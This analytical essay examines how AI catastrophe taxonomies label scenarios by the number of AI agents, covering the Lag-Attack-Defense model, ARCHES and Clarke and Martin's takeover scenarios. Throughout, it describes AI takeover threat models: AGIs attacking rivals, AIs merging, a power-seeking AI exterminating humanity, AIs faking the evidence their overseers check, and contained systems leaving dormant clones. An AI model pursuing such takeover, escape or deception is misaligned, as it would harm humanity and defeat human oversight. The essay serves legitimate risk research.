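# Representing Changing Agent Counts in AI Threat Taxonomies and Scenario Models

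## What it means to label an AI threat scenario by its number of agents

An AI threat taxonomy sorts the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Researchers choose a few features, such as how fast events move, whether anyone intended harm and how many AI systems take part, and classify every scenario by each one. A scenario with one dominant AI is called "unipolar", and a scenario with several AIs of comparable power is called "multipolar".

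The number of agents can change during a scenario because rivals may merge, one system may destroy another, or a new one may appear later. A single label for the whole scenario then has to refer to some moment within it, and authors seldom state which one.

### What the labels are for

People want these labels mostly to choose countermeasures. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six kinds of risk along seven dimensions, including polarity, and lists countermeasures by value. Three are specific to "multi-agent" risks: mapping how agents interact, building infrastructure for AI agents, and modelling threats for multi-agent systems. None are specific to "single agent" risks, for which the paper only refers readers to the measures listed elsewhere. Someone who mislabels a multi-agent risk as "single agent" therefore misses all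 three measures, while the opposite mistake mostly creates extra work.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) links label to response even more closely. The paper covers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly incidents into adversarial ones, where an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, which arise from the way many systems and institutions fit together. Adversarial incidents call for step-by-step escalation, while accidental ones call for circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like a trading halt on a stock exchange.

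The number of agents varies across this scheme's examples but is not one of its formal levels. Gruetzemacher borrows a definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report that covers "one or more" systems. The adversarial example is a single power-seeking agent, whereas two of the three accidental examples involve many systems that interact too fast for human oversight or compete for resources until the competition gets out of control. A scenario that begins as runaway competition among many systems and ends with one hostile survivor would therefore move from the accidental branch to the adversarial one, and the circuit-breakers that suited its early stage might do very little later. Gruetzemacher does allow that some cases overlap.

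A scenario's label also determines which event a probability estimate refers to. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) splits the argument for catastrophe into six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and estimates a probability of roughly 5% by 2070 (a 2022 update raised this to more than 10%). The estimate covers any permanent loss of human power, whether to one AI system or to many.

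In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that a single superintelligence ends up shaping the future (a unipolar outcome), given at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their model, a first AGI prepares an attack, and a second arrives later and prepares a defence. With their illustrative numbers, the chance of a unipolar outcome is 92% or higher if the second AGI lags by months while attacks and defences take days. The chance drops to about 0.3% if the lag averages only half the time an attack needs and defence is very quick. Every run of the model begins with one AGI, so a forecaster who labelled scenarios by how they start could accept all the model's assumptions and would still call every run unipolar, including those that end with several superintelligences.

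The remaining use of the label is to compare scenarios by different authors. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places twelve published scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence, so that policymakers can see how far apart they lie. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether the intent lay with states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. Neither paper counts agents. Adding a polarity column to such a comparison is easy, but the column is informative only if the compiler labels every scenario at the same point in its story. Otherwise two rows may differ merely because the compiler labelled one scenario by its opening and another by its ending.

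### Polarity, singletons and decisive advantage

The term "polarity" comes from international relations, where it describes how states share power in a given period. The Cold War had two poles, the United States and the Soviet Union, and the 1990s had one. Writers on AI use the same term but usually don't specify the period it applies to.

In AI usage, one agent holds decisive power in a unipolar scenario, and several agents hold comparable power in a multipolar one. Carlsmith takes "unipolar" from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and uses it to mean that a single misaligned agent comes to dominate the world. In the multipolar counterpart, many misaligned systems with similar capabilities compete and bargain with each other while humans have no say. Both terms concern power as well as number, so a world with one very powerful system and forty weak ones is unipolar. Its agent count,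 however, is forty-one, where agent count means the number of separate agents at a given time, under some stated and usually disputable rule for what counts as one.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. By his definition, a singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, or even a universal, self-enforcing moral code, provided the code coordinates behaviour well enough. A singleton can also contain huge numbers of independent agents pursuing their own goals. The word therefore does not mean "only one AI", though people often use it that way. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), for instance, the singleton is a lone AGI that controls everything.

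Decisive strategic advantage, also from Bostrom's 2014 book, is a lead in technology and other relevant areas large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Bostrom separates having this advantage from being willing to use it. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* combines the two, arguing that an option nobody would ever take can hardly be decisive. Under its working definition, the holder must be able to stop every rival from developing stronger technology while continuing its own development, and must plausibly have the political will to do so. Under Bostrom's definition, an agent could hold a decisive advantage for months before creating a singleton, or never create one. During those months, its rivals would still exist and add to the agent count.

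### How the count changes

The number of agents falls when agents merge or one eliminates another, and rises when an agent splits or a new one enters. Under some counting rules, it also falls when several agents form a coalition, and under some it rises when an agent copies itself.

Even hostile AIs might merge, because merging can use up fewer resources than war. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how AI systems might gain and keep power, gives an example in which the weaker of two AIs holds 30% of their combined resources. The weaker AI negotiates a surrender, and the stronger one rewrites itself to want to spend some share of the total, anywhere from nothing to 30%, on the weaker one's goals. The two agents then become a single agent with a blend of their goals.

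Elimination is the change that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model. Write AT for the time the first AGI needs to plan and carry out its attack, DT for the time the second needs to mount a defence, and LT for the lag between them. The first AGI wins, and the outcome is unipolar, whenever

AT < LT + DT.

If the first AGI's attack takes ten days, a second AGI starts running on day four, and the second AGI's defence takes eight days, the attack succeeds because the defence would not be ready until day twelve. But two capable systems exist from day four to day ten. A scenario with a unipolar outcome can therefore include a period that is not unipolar.

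Coalitions are harder to count because their members still exist after joining. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of an enforceable treaty that sets up one international AI project and punishes defectors. The leaders of the participating countries would then collectively hold a decisive advantage. Whether they count as one agent or several depends on the counting rule.

Copying also makes agents hard to count. An AI that captures a rival's hardware could run itself on it, and Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant clones on scattered devices. Copying increases the number of programs, but it is less clear that it increases the number of agents. *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with identical goals coordinate so well that they can be treated as a single agent, in which case copying adds power but no agents. That assumption stops applying,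 and one agent splits into several, when the copies develop different goals or part of a large system stops following central control.

New entrants are the most ordinary of these changes and perhaps the easiest to forget. Carlsmith expects that once a few actors can build advanced planning systems, more and more will be able to, unless someone actively tries to prevent it. A scenario that starts with two such systems could have twenty a few years later without any dramatic event.

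*Paths to singleton* argues that multipolar situations can become singletons but that singletons are always stable, because a singleton has both the motive and the means to suppress challengers. Bostrom claims only that a singleton *might* be perpetually stable, for example if surveillance and other security technologies let it head off internal challenges. The stronger claim implies that the number of agents can never rise again once it has fallen to one, while Bostrom's leaves open that it could.

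### Start, decisive moment, end state

There are three obvious points in a scenario at which to count the agents. The starting configuration is the number of agents and their relative power when the scenario begins. The decisive moment is the point after which nobody can reverse the outcome. The end state is the arrangement of agents that persists afterward.

A scenario's start, decisive moment and end state can each be hard to identify. Someone has to choose whether the scenario begins with the first dangerous system or the first hostile act. Some scenarios have no decisive moment. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a society depends on AI for so long that it loses its survival skills or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. Identifying the end state depends on how long a situation must last before it "persists". *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes its many-AI future as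 either a more or less stable equilibrium or "at least a long period" with many AIs of roughly equal power. The equilibrium is an end state, but the long period could be an intermediate stage.

An invented case shows how a scenario's label depends on when its agents are counted. By March, five rival AI systems of about equal strength are active, all beyond their makers' control. None is yet as powerful as a government. Two of them merge in May. The merged system destroys another in June, and the remaining two merge in August, leaving two systems. By October these two hold so much of the world's computing and power supply that no government could shut either down. In December one defeats the other and rules alone.

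Three careful analysts write this up. The one who labels by the start sees five systems and writes "multipolar". The one who labels by the decisive moment goes to October, when humans lost the ability to reverse things, and finds two. That is "bipolar" in the vocabulary of international relations, or "multipolar" again if the taxonomy has only two boxes, and then the box hides the fact that these two analysts were counting different things. The analyst who labels by the end state writes "unipolar". They agree on every event and every date. (A fourth might object that October was decisive only for humans, and that the contest between the machines stayed open until December.)

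Published definitions disagree about the case in much the same way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define polarity by who shapes the future, which makes the case unipolar. Chin asks whether harm arises from interactions and cannot be traced to a single agent. By that test the case is probably multi-agent, and the December victory hardly matters.

This ambiguity came up in the comments on the forecasting site Manifold, under a question about "unipolar AI takeoff", *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. A user asked whether the question concerned the winner of the race or the race itself. Jacy Anthis, who had made the original prediction, replied that a takeoff is unipolar if the first superintelligence appears, then becomes more powerful than any single government, and only then a second superintelligence appears. If all five systems in the invented case are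 superintelligences, the takeoff is not unipolar by this test, even though there is a single ruler in December, because the second superintelligence existed well before any of them became more powerful than a government.

Anthis spelled out the order in response to a question. Most taxonomies don't state which point in a scenario their labels describe, so readers have to infer it from the definitions. Sometimes one word is enough, since a label attached to an "outcome" presumably describes the end state. Carlsmith's phrase for the unipolar case, an agent that "comes to dominate", also suggests the end state, but the multipolar example beside it describes a continuing condition that could occur at almost any stage. Chin's definition has no time reference.

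## Labelling by the number of agents at the start

Anyone can check a label that describes how a scenario starts, because the names of the leading AI developers are public and analysts publish estimates of the gaps between them. A label for the decisive moment or the end state is a forecast. The start is also when people can still choose countermeasures. A government deciding today whether to pay for tools that track how AI agents interact can count the current developers. It can't know whether one of them will eventually absorb or destroy the others, and by the time it finds out, the tools may be useless.

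Few authors make this case outright, though two taxonomies come close. The case also depends on the starting number helping to predict what happens later. If scenarios with the same starting number regularly end differently, the label is easy to check but little help in making decisions.

### Chin's polarity dimension

Chin assigns a polarity to each of six catastrophic risks and illustrates each risk with an example pathway from hazard to harm.

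| Risk | Polarity | Example pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Single-agent | A malicious actor uses a biological design tool to make and release a pathogen |
| Cyber offence | Single-agent | A malicious actor uses a capable model to attack targets such as critical infrastructure |
| Sudden loss of control | Single-agent | A superintelligent AI makes bioweapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity |
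| Gradual loss of control | Multi-agent | AIs displace human workers until people lose their autonomy |
| Environmental | Variable | Data centres raise demand for carbon-intensive power |
| Geopolitical | Variable | A race to develop AI raises tensions until war breaks out |

Chin labels a dimension "variable" when it has no specific bearing on a risk. A scenario that began with five AIs and ended with one would not get that label just because the number of agents changed.

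Chin doesn't tie any of these values to a point in time, and the single-agent values don't seem to come from counting AI systems at any point. On biological weapons, Chin reports that language models combined with biological tools pose a clearer risk than language models alone, and that combination involves at least two systems. On cyber offence, Chin cites research in which teams of language-model agents exploit software flaws. Chin still labels both risks "single-agent", presumably because an investigator could trace the harm to one culprit.

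The countermeasures fit a label based on the starting number of agents better than the definition does. Chin's three multi-agent measures, such as mapping how agents interact, are all preparations that do the most good if begun before the agents interact at scale. For sudden loss of control, Chin puts most of the effort into early prevention, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Gradual loss of control is harder to prevent that early because people want generally capable AI for its benefits, so most of the work comes later, in managing how society absorbs the technology.

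### How many AIs the sudden-loss example contains

Chin's pathway for sudden loss of control comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a work of fiction that begins with several AIs. An American company called OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months. They include at least two American companies and a Chinese one, DeepCent, which trails by about six months in mid-2026, so there are at least four developers in total. Several rival AIs have already matched or passed the model that OpenBrain offered the public at the end of 2025.

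The scenario has two endings, and humanity dies in the one called "race". *My response to AI 2027* (2025) quotes the passage, in which a single AI, Consensus-1, does the killing. Consensus-1 expands its factories and solar panels around the remaining humans for about three months. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

Chin's "single-agent" therefore describes the end of the scenario. It could also describe the start if the scenario begins where Chin's flowchart does, with a superintelligent AI already developed and deployed. But most of the useful choices in *AI 2027* come earlier. At the branch point, OpenBrain has frightening though speculative evidence that its AI is plotting against it, and must either continue or go back to a less capable model. China is only a few months behind, which is a major reason to continue. The label "single-agent"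 alone would not prompt a policymaker to think about that rivalry.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, has different starting conditions and a very different plot from the group's earlier one. OpenBrain starts with two strong American rivals, each only one month behind, while DeepCent trails by over six months. OpenBrain's AI lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and that copy merges with DeepCent's AI. The two American rivals also merge. The US government shuts down OpenBrain's AI and sells most of the company's computing power to the merged firm.

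Both stories have about four developers, but the writers changed the gap between those developers. They also changed how the misaligned AI responds to a shutdown, made alignment slightly easier, and made the government more competent and the AIs more persuasive, so the new plot is weak evidence about the effect of starting gaps. It does show which starting fact experienced scenario writers thought worth varying.

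### Counting development teams

A second taxonomy counts developers instead of AIs. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop the transformation. They call it "misaligned" if humans could not survive the result. A deployment event happens when someone deploys such a technology, or when a technology already in use becomes one. They sort these events with a decision tree written for AI developers:

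1. If no single team was primarily responsible for developing the technology, the event is *uncoordinated development*.
2. If one team was responsible but failed to recognise that the technology would be prepotent, it is *unrecognised prepotence*.
3. If the team recognised that but failed to see the misalignment, it is *unrecognised misalignment*.
4. If the team recognised both and the deployment happened without its permission, it is *involuntary deployment*.
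5. If the team permitted it, it is *voluntary deployment*.

The tree first classifies scenarios by who built the technology, a fact about the period before the catastrophe. In the example for the first branch, Group A deploys a system that manages machine-learning development but lacks a key ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm. Group A's system learns about it, acquires the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Two teams contributed to one dangerous AI, so counting AIs would label the scenario "unipolar", while the tree labels it "uncoordinated". The tree's label is more useful for prevention, because someone needed to assess whether publicly available algorithms and hardware could combine into something dangerous, and neither team was responsible for doing so.

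Counting teams also avoids a problem of definition. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. A single system in this sense could be a society of machines, and it would be unclear how many agents it contained.

By their own account, however, a scenario that starts with one team and one AI may fit that description only briefly. Under their multiplicity thesis, once one person can effectively delegate work to one powerful AI, there will soon be incentives to multiply that arrangement. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may fall out over how to use the system. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other groups have reasons to replicate what the system does.

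They conclude that researchers should work out safe ways for many people to delegate to many AIs before anyone needs them. If they are right, people choosing countermeasures at the start should sometimes plan for the number of agents they expect later. This weakens the argument from timing, because the agents present at the best time to act may not be the ones that matter most.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

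A model can be used to test whether the number of agents at the start determines the outcome, at least under the model's own assumptions. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defense model, the attacking AGI and its later rival each go through a "takeoff", which begins when the AGI comes into existence and ends once it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and execute an attack or a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers another actor unless that actor has already mounted a defence. Takeoff time (TT) is the same for both AGIs. The lag (LT) is the time between the starts of their takeoffs, while attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) each count from the end of an AGI's own takeoff.

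The simple version rests on eight assumptions. There are only two AGIs, and both know which came first. Only the first can attack, and only the second can defend. Each acts as soon as it can, without knowing what the other has chosen. An attack succeeds if and only if its target has not finished a defence. There is one round of action, and the two cannot avoid the conflict by bargaining, which rules out mergers and coalitions.

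To derive the rule, start the clock when the first AGI begins its takeoff. Its attack is ready at TT + AT. The second AGI begins LT later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The outcome is unipolar exactly when the attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT.

Subtracting DT from both sides gives LT > AT − DT. The second AGI survives only if its lag is shorter than the extra time that attacking takes compared with defending.

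Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20, with day 0 at the end of the first AGI's takeoff. If the second AGI finishes takeoff 5 days later, its defence is ready on day 25, so the attack on day 30 fails and the outcome is multipolar. If the lag is 15 days, the defence would not be ready until day 35, five days too late, and the outcome is unipolar. The outcome changes from multipolar to unipolar at a lag of 10 days.

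Both cases start with one AGI and soon have two, so the agent count is the same in each, whether the analyst counts before the second AGI arrives or just after. A starting label of "two agents, 15 days apart" is much more informative than "two agents", provided someone also has an idea of the attack and defence times.

When the three times are uncertain, so is whether the outcome will be unipolar. In one of their examples, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the times as normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 for lag and attack and 1 for defence. With those standard deviations, in days, LT + DT − AT in the two cases above has a mean of −5 or +5 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. The probability of a unipolar outcome is then about 13% when the expected lag is 5 days and 87% when it is 15.

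The lag makes no difference if defence takes longer than attack, because the second AGI then loses even if it starts at the same instant as the first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that this is fairly likely. If an attacker and a defender can each find only one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, which is improbable. With far more resources, the defender can find and fix nearly every flaw, so the advantage may move to defence. A starting label that includes the lag is therefore most useful when attacks take longer than defences and the lag is small enough to leave the result open.

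Decisions made at the start can change the result without changing the number of agents or the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively regard multipolar outcomes as safer for humanity, propose limiting the resources available to AGIs. In their example, the attack time is 100, the defence time is 50 and the lag is 51. The defence would be ready at 101, so the attacker wins. If scarcer resources increase the attack and defence times by half, the attack takes 150 and the defence is ready at 126, so both AGIs survive.

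They also suggest increasing the number of AGI projects, which would fill the gaps between levels of capability and so shorten the lag. The two-agent model accounts for the number of developers only through this effect on the lag.

### When either AGI can attack

The variable-roles version drops the assumption that the leader must be the attacker. Each AGI can attack, defend or pursue its other goals, and picks whichever has the highest expected utility given its beliefs. The leader's attack succeeds under the same condition as before, or if the follower doesn't defend. A follower that attacks a defending leader has to make up its own delay, so it wins only if

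AT + LT < DT.

With an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 20, no follower can meet this condition, but a follower can still win if the leader neither attacks nor defends. The 15-day case previously could end only with the leader in sole control. It could now also end with both AGIs pursuing their other goals and surviving, or with the follower attacking an unprepared leader and ruling alone, which is still a unipolar outcome. So the number of AGIs and the lag together no longer determine the outcome, which also depends on what each AGI believes about the other and how much it would lose from a failed attack.

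Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that this changes much in practice. They expect a leader to attack anyway, since a failed attack would leave it roughly as well off as a successful defence, and a follower to hold back for fear that the leader will strike first. Both predictions depend on their guesses about how AGIs would value these outcomes. If a failed attack brought severe retaliation, a leader might well not attack.

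The starting number is a better guide to the outcome when there are more than two AGIs. An attacker then has to beat every rival, and each one adds another condition of the form AT < LT + DT. The attacker also has to divide its resources between attacks, which probably makes them take longer. When none of the AGIs knows its place in the order, the risk of being a laggard makes defending even more attractive. Under these conditions, having more agents at the start makes a multipolar outcome more likely, but a scenario that starts with six AGIs could still end with one survivor if the leader is far enough ahead.

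### How large a lead has to be

The model converts computing power, money and intelligence into time, so it doesn't specify how large a lead an agent would need in any of them. Two intuitions about the size of that lead conflict.

One argument from economics implies that the starting configuration is very useful for forecasting. To outcompete the rest of the world, a project would need a substantial share of whatever decides the contest, perhaps world output or the world's AI computing power. A single project could gain that share through an extraordinary concentration of resources or a sudden jump in capability far above the trend. Without either, a world that starts with several comparable developers should continue to have several.

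The other comes from history, where people have repeatedly gained enormous power without any large initial advantage. In 1920 Hitler controlled a tiny share of the world's wealth or manpower, and twenty years later he ruled much of Europe. If AIs can rise in the same way, the distribution of power at the start is a poor predictor of the distribution at the end, and a slight lead over the average might be enough.

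Hitler's career is good evidence that a small start can lead to catastrophic power, but much poorer evidence that it can lead to a decisive strategic advantage. He had to take over an existing state before he could threaten others, and a coalition with greater resources eventually defeated him. Using him as the example also leaves out the many agitators of 1920 who got nowhere. The economic intuition is also incomplete, because an attacker who finds one unpatched flaw may not need a large share of any resource.

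The speed of progress complicates both. If only AI development accelerates, a one-year lead might be worth what a hundred-year lead is worth today. If the whole economy speeds up equally, including the rate at which rivals copy each other, gaining that one-year lead would be as hard as gaining a hundred-year lead now. Something in between seems likely, because copying depends partly on human institutions, which probably speed up less than AI research does. Faster progress should therefore favour a single winner. This is consistent with takeoff time cancelling out in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, because the model holds the lag fixed in months and faster progress makes each of those months count for more.

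### How far apart developers are

Competition for the leading AI model is close. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using its data, The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks. In its 2026 scenario, AI Futures Project describes "a few" companies competing for first place at the start of that year, unlike *AI 2027*, which has a single dominant American firm.

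The gaps are longer further behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) adds that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

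All of these periods are longer than the 10-day dividing line in the worked example. If attacks took 30 days and defences 20, a developer only seven weeks behind would be too late. If an attack instead took three months longer than a defence, a developer seven weeks behind would survive, but one four months behind would not. Seven weeks is how long a model stays on top, which is only a rough guide to how far behind the next developer is. Either outcome is possible with today's number of developers, and the attack and defence times that would determine which one occurs are guesses.

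Even the lag is harder to observe than the case for a starting label suggests. Companies release models at intervals, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the follower with the nearest frontier model above or below it, but either comparison will misjudge the time. The analyst can instead fit smooth trend lines and compare those. The choice of method can change the estimate by months. The average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was 8 index points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, 8 points is more than six months, while Epoch AI's direct measurement was four months. These measurements also miss any model that a company has built but not released.

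A lag can mean different things as well. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the *calendar lag*, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from the *catch-up time*, which is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. The follower advances partly through its own research, at speed a, and partly by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G when the leader stops, and the follower's own research keeps a constant speed, the catch-up time is

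(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

Catching up takes longer than the follower's initial lag because there is less to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's illustrative calibration, which also lets research speed up, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With as much computing power as the leader, the follower needs only 4.4 months.

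Catch-up time also shrinks during a pause. If both sides stop developing more capable models but computing power keeps growing, a follower that secretly resumes development will advance faster the later it resumes. In the calibration, it would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the capability gap stays the same. A lead recorded at the start can therefore become outdated during the pause.

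## Labelling by the number of agents at the decisive moment

A label recorded at the start of a scenario can be out of date by the time anyone loses control. Labelling by the decisive moment avoids this problem because the label then describes the agents that carry out the takeover, which is the event the taxonomy is meant to explain.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts only a single decisive event as a catastrophe and calls an existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". If Ord is right, other events matter because they lead to that moment or follow from it.

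There is also a practical argument for labelling scenarios this way. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, the day people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. Countermeasures have to work before that day. Some of the initial agents may be gone by then, and nobody can do much about agents that appear afterwards. A government preparing for a takeover therefore needs to know whether it will face one AI or many on that day.

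The number of AIs at that point also affects how capable each one has to be. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, point out that AIs that have similar goals or are good at cooperating can pool their resources, so each can be less capable and they can still take control together. A developer who tests each model separately for the ability to seize power could miss this danger.

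### Three variables for seven scenarios

Clarke and Martin define an AI takeover as a scenario in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. They use three variables to tell seven such scenarios apart:

- *Speed*: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest.
- *Polarity*: whether a single AI system takes over or many do.
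- *Alignment*: which undesirable goals the AIs pursue, and whether the cause is outer or inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, developers train the AI towards the wrong objective. In inner misalignment, the AI acquires a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

Two of the scenarios are fast. In "Brain-in-a-box", a single AI quickly becomes superintelligent and takes over. In "Flash economy", several AIs become superintelligent within months, and each comes to run much of an industry.

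The other five are slow, and one of them, "Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage", ends in a takeover by a single AI. Many AIs take over in the remaining four:

- In "What failure looks like, part 1", AIs pursue easily measured targets, such as a low rate of reported crime, and gradually gain more influence over society than people have.
- In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", AIs learn to fake the evidence people use to check on them.
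- In "Production Web", automated companies maximise output until they use up resources that humans need to survive.
- In "What failure looks like, part 2", AIs that picked up a drive for influence during training turn on humans during a crisis.

Of the four, only part 2 has inner-misaligned AIs. The other three differ in how far the training objective is from what people want. It is closest in part 1 and furthest in "Production Web".

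Clarke and Martin call the three variables sufficient only in the sense that they distinguish these seven scenarios. They list six more they find useful, including competitive pressure, how the AIs interact, and when and how the takeover becomes irreversible.

They don't explicitly say that polarity refers to the decisive moment. That reading is based on their question of who "takes over". But they define takeover as a lasting condition, so polarity could refer about as plausibly to the end state.

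But the three variables would no longer be enough to distinguish the scenarios if polarity referred to the start. "Soft takeoff" begins with many AIs, and Clarke and Martin allow the winner to be either outer- or inner-misaligned. The inner-misaligned version would then be labelled slow, multipolar and inner-misaligned, the same as "What failure looks like, part 2". The taxonomy would miss an important difference, since one AI defeats all its rivals in "Soft takeoff", while many AIs survive in "What failure looks like, part 2".

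### The seven scenarios at three moments

The table counts the powerful AIs in each scenario as Clarke and Martin describe it. "Open" means that they don't specify the number.

| Scenario | Start | Decisive moment | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box | One | One, after rapid self-improvement | Open |
| Flash economy | Several | Several, too well defended to stop | Several, each with its own territory |
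| What failure looks like, part 1 | Many | No discrete moment | Many |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Many | Many, able to fool or overpower humans | Open |
| Production Web | Many | Many, once humans cannot stop them | Open |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Many | Many, during a crisis | Many just afterwards, then open |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Many | One, far ahead of its rivals | Open |

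Between the start and the decisive moment, "Soft takeoff" changes from multipolar to unipolar, "What failure looks like, part 1" loses its label, and the other five scenarios keep theirs. Five of the seven end states are unspecified, counting that of "What failure looks like, part 2", for which Clarke and Martin describe only the immediate aftermath. A matrix of starting and final counts could therefore place only two of the scenarios without guesswork.

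Some of the open cells look easy to fill, since the AI in "Brain-in-a-box" presumably stays in charge, as does the winner of "Soft takeoff". But a ruling AI could also split, or build successors that turn against it. Clarke and Martin have little reason to discuss these possibilities, because humans have already lost by then.

The first cell in the table depends on which AI systems are counted as agents. "Brain-in-a-box" is set in a world broadly like today's, where several companies have AI systems of comparable ability. If those systems are counted, the scenario starts with several agents, and two labels change instead of one.

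Clarke and Martin warn that they might have misinterpreted other people's stories. They asked for corrections and reported receiving none, but the original versions of "Flash economy" and "What failure looks like, part 1" differ from Clarke and Martin's summaries in ways that affect the table.

### When the number changes before the takeover

"Soft takeoff" best shows how labelling a scenario by its decisive moment can be useful. In it, AI progress is much faster than today but has no sudden jump, and companies deploy many AIs across the economy. Each AI has some incentive to obey the authorities. Then one buys more hardware, puts more effort into improving itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat all opposition. By then the other AIs' goals don't affect the outcome, so "unipolar" correctly identifies the source of the danger.

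However, "unipolar" leaves out the earlier rivalry, as does Chin's "single-agent" label for sudden loss of control, and that rivalry matters for choosing countermeasures. A rule that stopped any one project from acquiring too much computing power might prevent the whole sequence.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo describes a serious mistake in his earlier argument for this scenario. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares the leading project and its rival to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the time between them stays the same. If 90% of the leader's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

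If a project gets most of its ideas from public research, its lead in time shrinks as general progress speeds up, even if it keeps its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. However, the disaster he now found most plausible was a version of "What failure looks like, part 2", in which many AIs take over. The one label that clearly changes therefore belongs to a scenario that its author came to consider less likely. A taxonomy still has to classify unlikely scenarios, but this is a reason not to judge the whole method by this one.

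In "Flash economy", the number of agents also changes, although the label stays the same. Clarke and Martin say that sharing capabilities makes multipolarity possible and that a later agreement to divide territory locks it in. In Critch's original story, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a company releases software for building "decentralised autonomous organisations", which do business without human managers. Five of these organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Within six months, construction begins on large, well-defended facilities.

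Early in the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the other two, but they divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors to avoid a conflict. Each organisation then fortifies its sector in case of war with the others.

This sounds more like a truce than a permanent settlement. A war could later reduce the three powers to one, so the end state is open in Critch's version. The date of the decisive moment is also uncertain. Humans might lose their last chance when construction begins, with dozens of these organisations active, or in the second year, when three are far more powerful than the rest. The exact number of agents depends on the date, but the label is "multipolar" either way. A later war between the winners would not change it, because humans would still have lost to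 several AIs.

### Scenarios with no decisive moment

The main objection to this way of labelling is that some scenarios have no decisive moment. Clarke and Martin say that "What failure looks like, part 1" has no discrete point at which it becomes irreversible, because AI systems gain influence gradually.

This scenario is too prominent to set aside as an exception. Clarke and Martin cite a survey in which AI safety and governance researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each scenario was to be the cause. On average, they gave 18% to part 1 and 16% each to part 2 and to scenarios like "Brain-in-a-box".

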